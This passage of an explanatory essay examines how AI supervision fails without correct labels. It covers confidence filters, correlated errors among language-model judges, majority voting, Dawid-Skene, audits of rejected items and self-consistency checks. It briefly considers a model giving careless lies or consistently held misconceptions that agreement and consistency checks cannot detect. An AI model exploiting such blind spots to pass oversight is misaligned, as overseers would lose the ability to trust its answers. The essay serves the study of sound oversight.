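Selective training beat plain training by about 2.5 points on every task. But on SciQ and BoolQ, most of that improvement remained when the student did not use its estimates, so the extra training on ARC's correct answers may have helped more than choosing between labels did. The supervisor had also learned each task from correct labels.

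The researchers tested the estimates by calculating the chance that a question the student got right received a higher estimate than one it got wrong. Guessing would give 50%. After training on ARC, the figure was 89% on SciQ and about 80% on BoolQ and CosmosQA, but only 48% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Training on GSM8K's correct answers raised the GSM8K figure to 69%. A developer who used the ARC-trained filter on mathematics would still get estimates that looked confident, and would need correct answers to discover that they were useless.

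Neither filter contradicts Li and Cai's theorem, because both learned from correct labels. In most of the experiments those labels came from a different dataset, so the filters also assume that signs of correctness mean the same thing on both datasets. The theorem allows for such outside knowledge but implies that unlabelled data can't confirm it. The assumption is reasonable when both datasets are multiple-choice questions, but much harder to defend when people can solve the problems in the labelled dataset and not those in the other.

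### When supervisors agree

Disagreement between supervisors reveals errors even when the correct answers are unknown. If two supervisors give different answers to 20 of 100 yes-or-no questions, one of them is wrong each time, so they average at least 10 errors each. Their agreement on the other 80 questions doesn't show whether they made errors there, because both could be right or both could be wrong.

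Developers often treat agreement among supervisors as evidence that an answer is correct, usually by taking a majority vote. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) explains that errors tend to cancel out if they are uncorrelated and each voter does better than chance. Otherwise, voting can increase errors. Suppose three supervisors each get 20 of 100 questions wrong, and every wrong answer is shared by exactly two of them. The majority is then wrong on 30.

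Language models tend to make the same errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine models was equivalent to only about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. But identifying the best model requires correct answers, so a developer without them might still prefer the vote.

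Models can make the same mistakes without sharing a bias. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out that some questions may be harder for all models. Using more accurate models doesn't remove the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more correlated errors, consistent with the results of Goel and colleagues.

Chang and Zhang (2026) prove in *Multi-Agent Screening* that agreement can't distinguish a right consensus from a wrong one if the models' answers depend on the truth only through a representation they all share. Adding more such models doesn't help. In their example, three AI reviewers recommend 200 of 1,000 papers. If the reviewers share a representation, their recommendations are equally compatible with human experts accepting all 200 or none.

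Shared errors also limit the Dawid-Skene method, a statistical method that estimates each rater's accuracy from the pattern of agreement among raters. It assumes that, for a given correct answer, raters make errors independently. If three engineers all apply the same outdated rule to structural plans, with occasional slips, the method could treat compliance with that rule as the correct answer and rate all three as highly accurate. The shared error would not be detectable from their labels.

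Li and Cai show what would follow if an assumption of this type were true. If there are at least three supervisors, and each one's errors are unrelated to what the other supervisors' students learn, unlabelled data determine the best mixture except for one number, which a few anchors can estimate. Whether training on that mixture improves on the supervisors' labels remains unknown.

Agreement between labels can still help identify wrong ones in practice. *Where LLM Annotators Fail* (2026) took several networks of linked documents and compared language models' label for each document with the labels of the documents linked to it. On one dataset, agreement averaged 79% for correct labels and 25% for wrong ones. On another, the figures were 48% and 41%, so agreement was barely informative. The researchers needed correct labels to find out how informative agreement was on each dataset.

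*Trust Functions* tested a filter that kept only the weak labels on which two supervisors agreed. The filter raised the OLMo2-13B student's accuracy on knowledge questions from 74.7% to 76.7%, well below the 80.9% reached with trust scores. For the three largest Qwen students, it did worse than choosing weak labels at random.

Chang and Zhang propose an audit in which someone who can judge correctly examines a random sample of the items that the models rejected. In their example, the models recommend 200 of 1,000 papers. Experts who judge only those 200 and accept 120 learn nothing about the other 800. Auditing 192 of the 800 would estimate what share of all 1,000 papers were acceptable but missed, to within five percentage points with 95% confidence. The sample doesn't need to grow when more reviewers are added. A developer who filters weak labels should likewise check some of the discarded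 ones, because checking only the accepted labels can't show how many good labels the filter removed.

### When a model is consistent with itself

Some checks compare a model's answers with one another. *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* suggests testing whether a model's probabilities obey the rules of probability, and whether its answer to a large task matches the result of solving the parts separately and combining them. If a model gives a 70% probability that a bridge is safe and a 50% probability that it is unsafe, we know at least one figure is wrong without inspecting the bridge. But probabilities of 70% and 30% would pass the check whether or not the bridge is safe.

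A consistency check therefore misses a consistently held misconception for the same reason that a vote misses a shared one. Asking a question in different words can expose a guess or a careless lie, but an engineer who sincerely believes the outdated rule will apply it however the question is worded. Splitting the task into parts helps more if people can check the parts, because those checks supply correct answers. The post also mentions that developers might be able to verify a few answers at extremely high cost. Developers could use these answers as reference points, and a random sample of them would provide evidence that no amount of agreement or consistency can.
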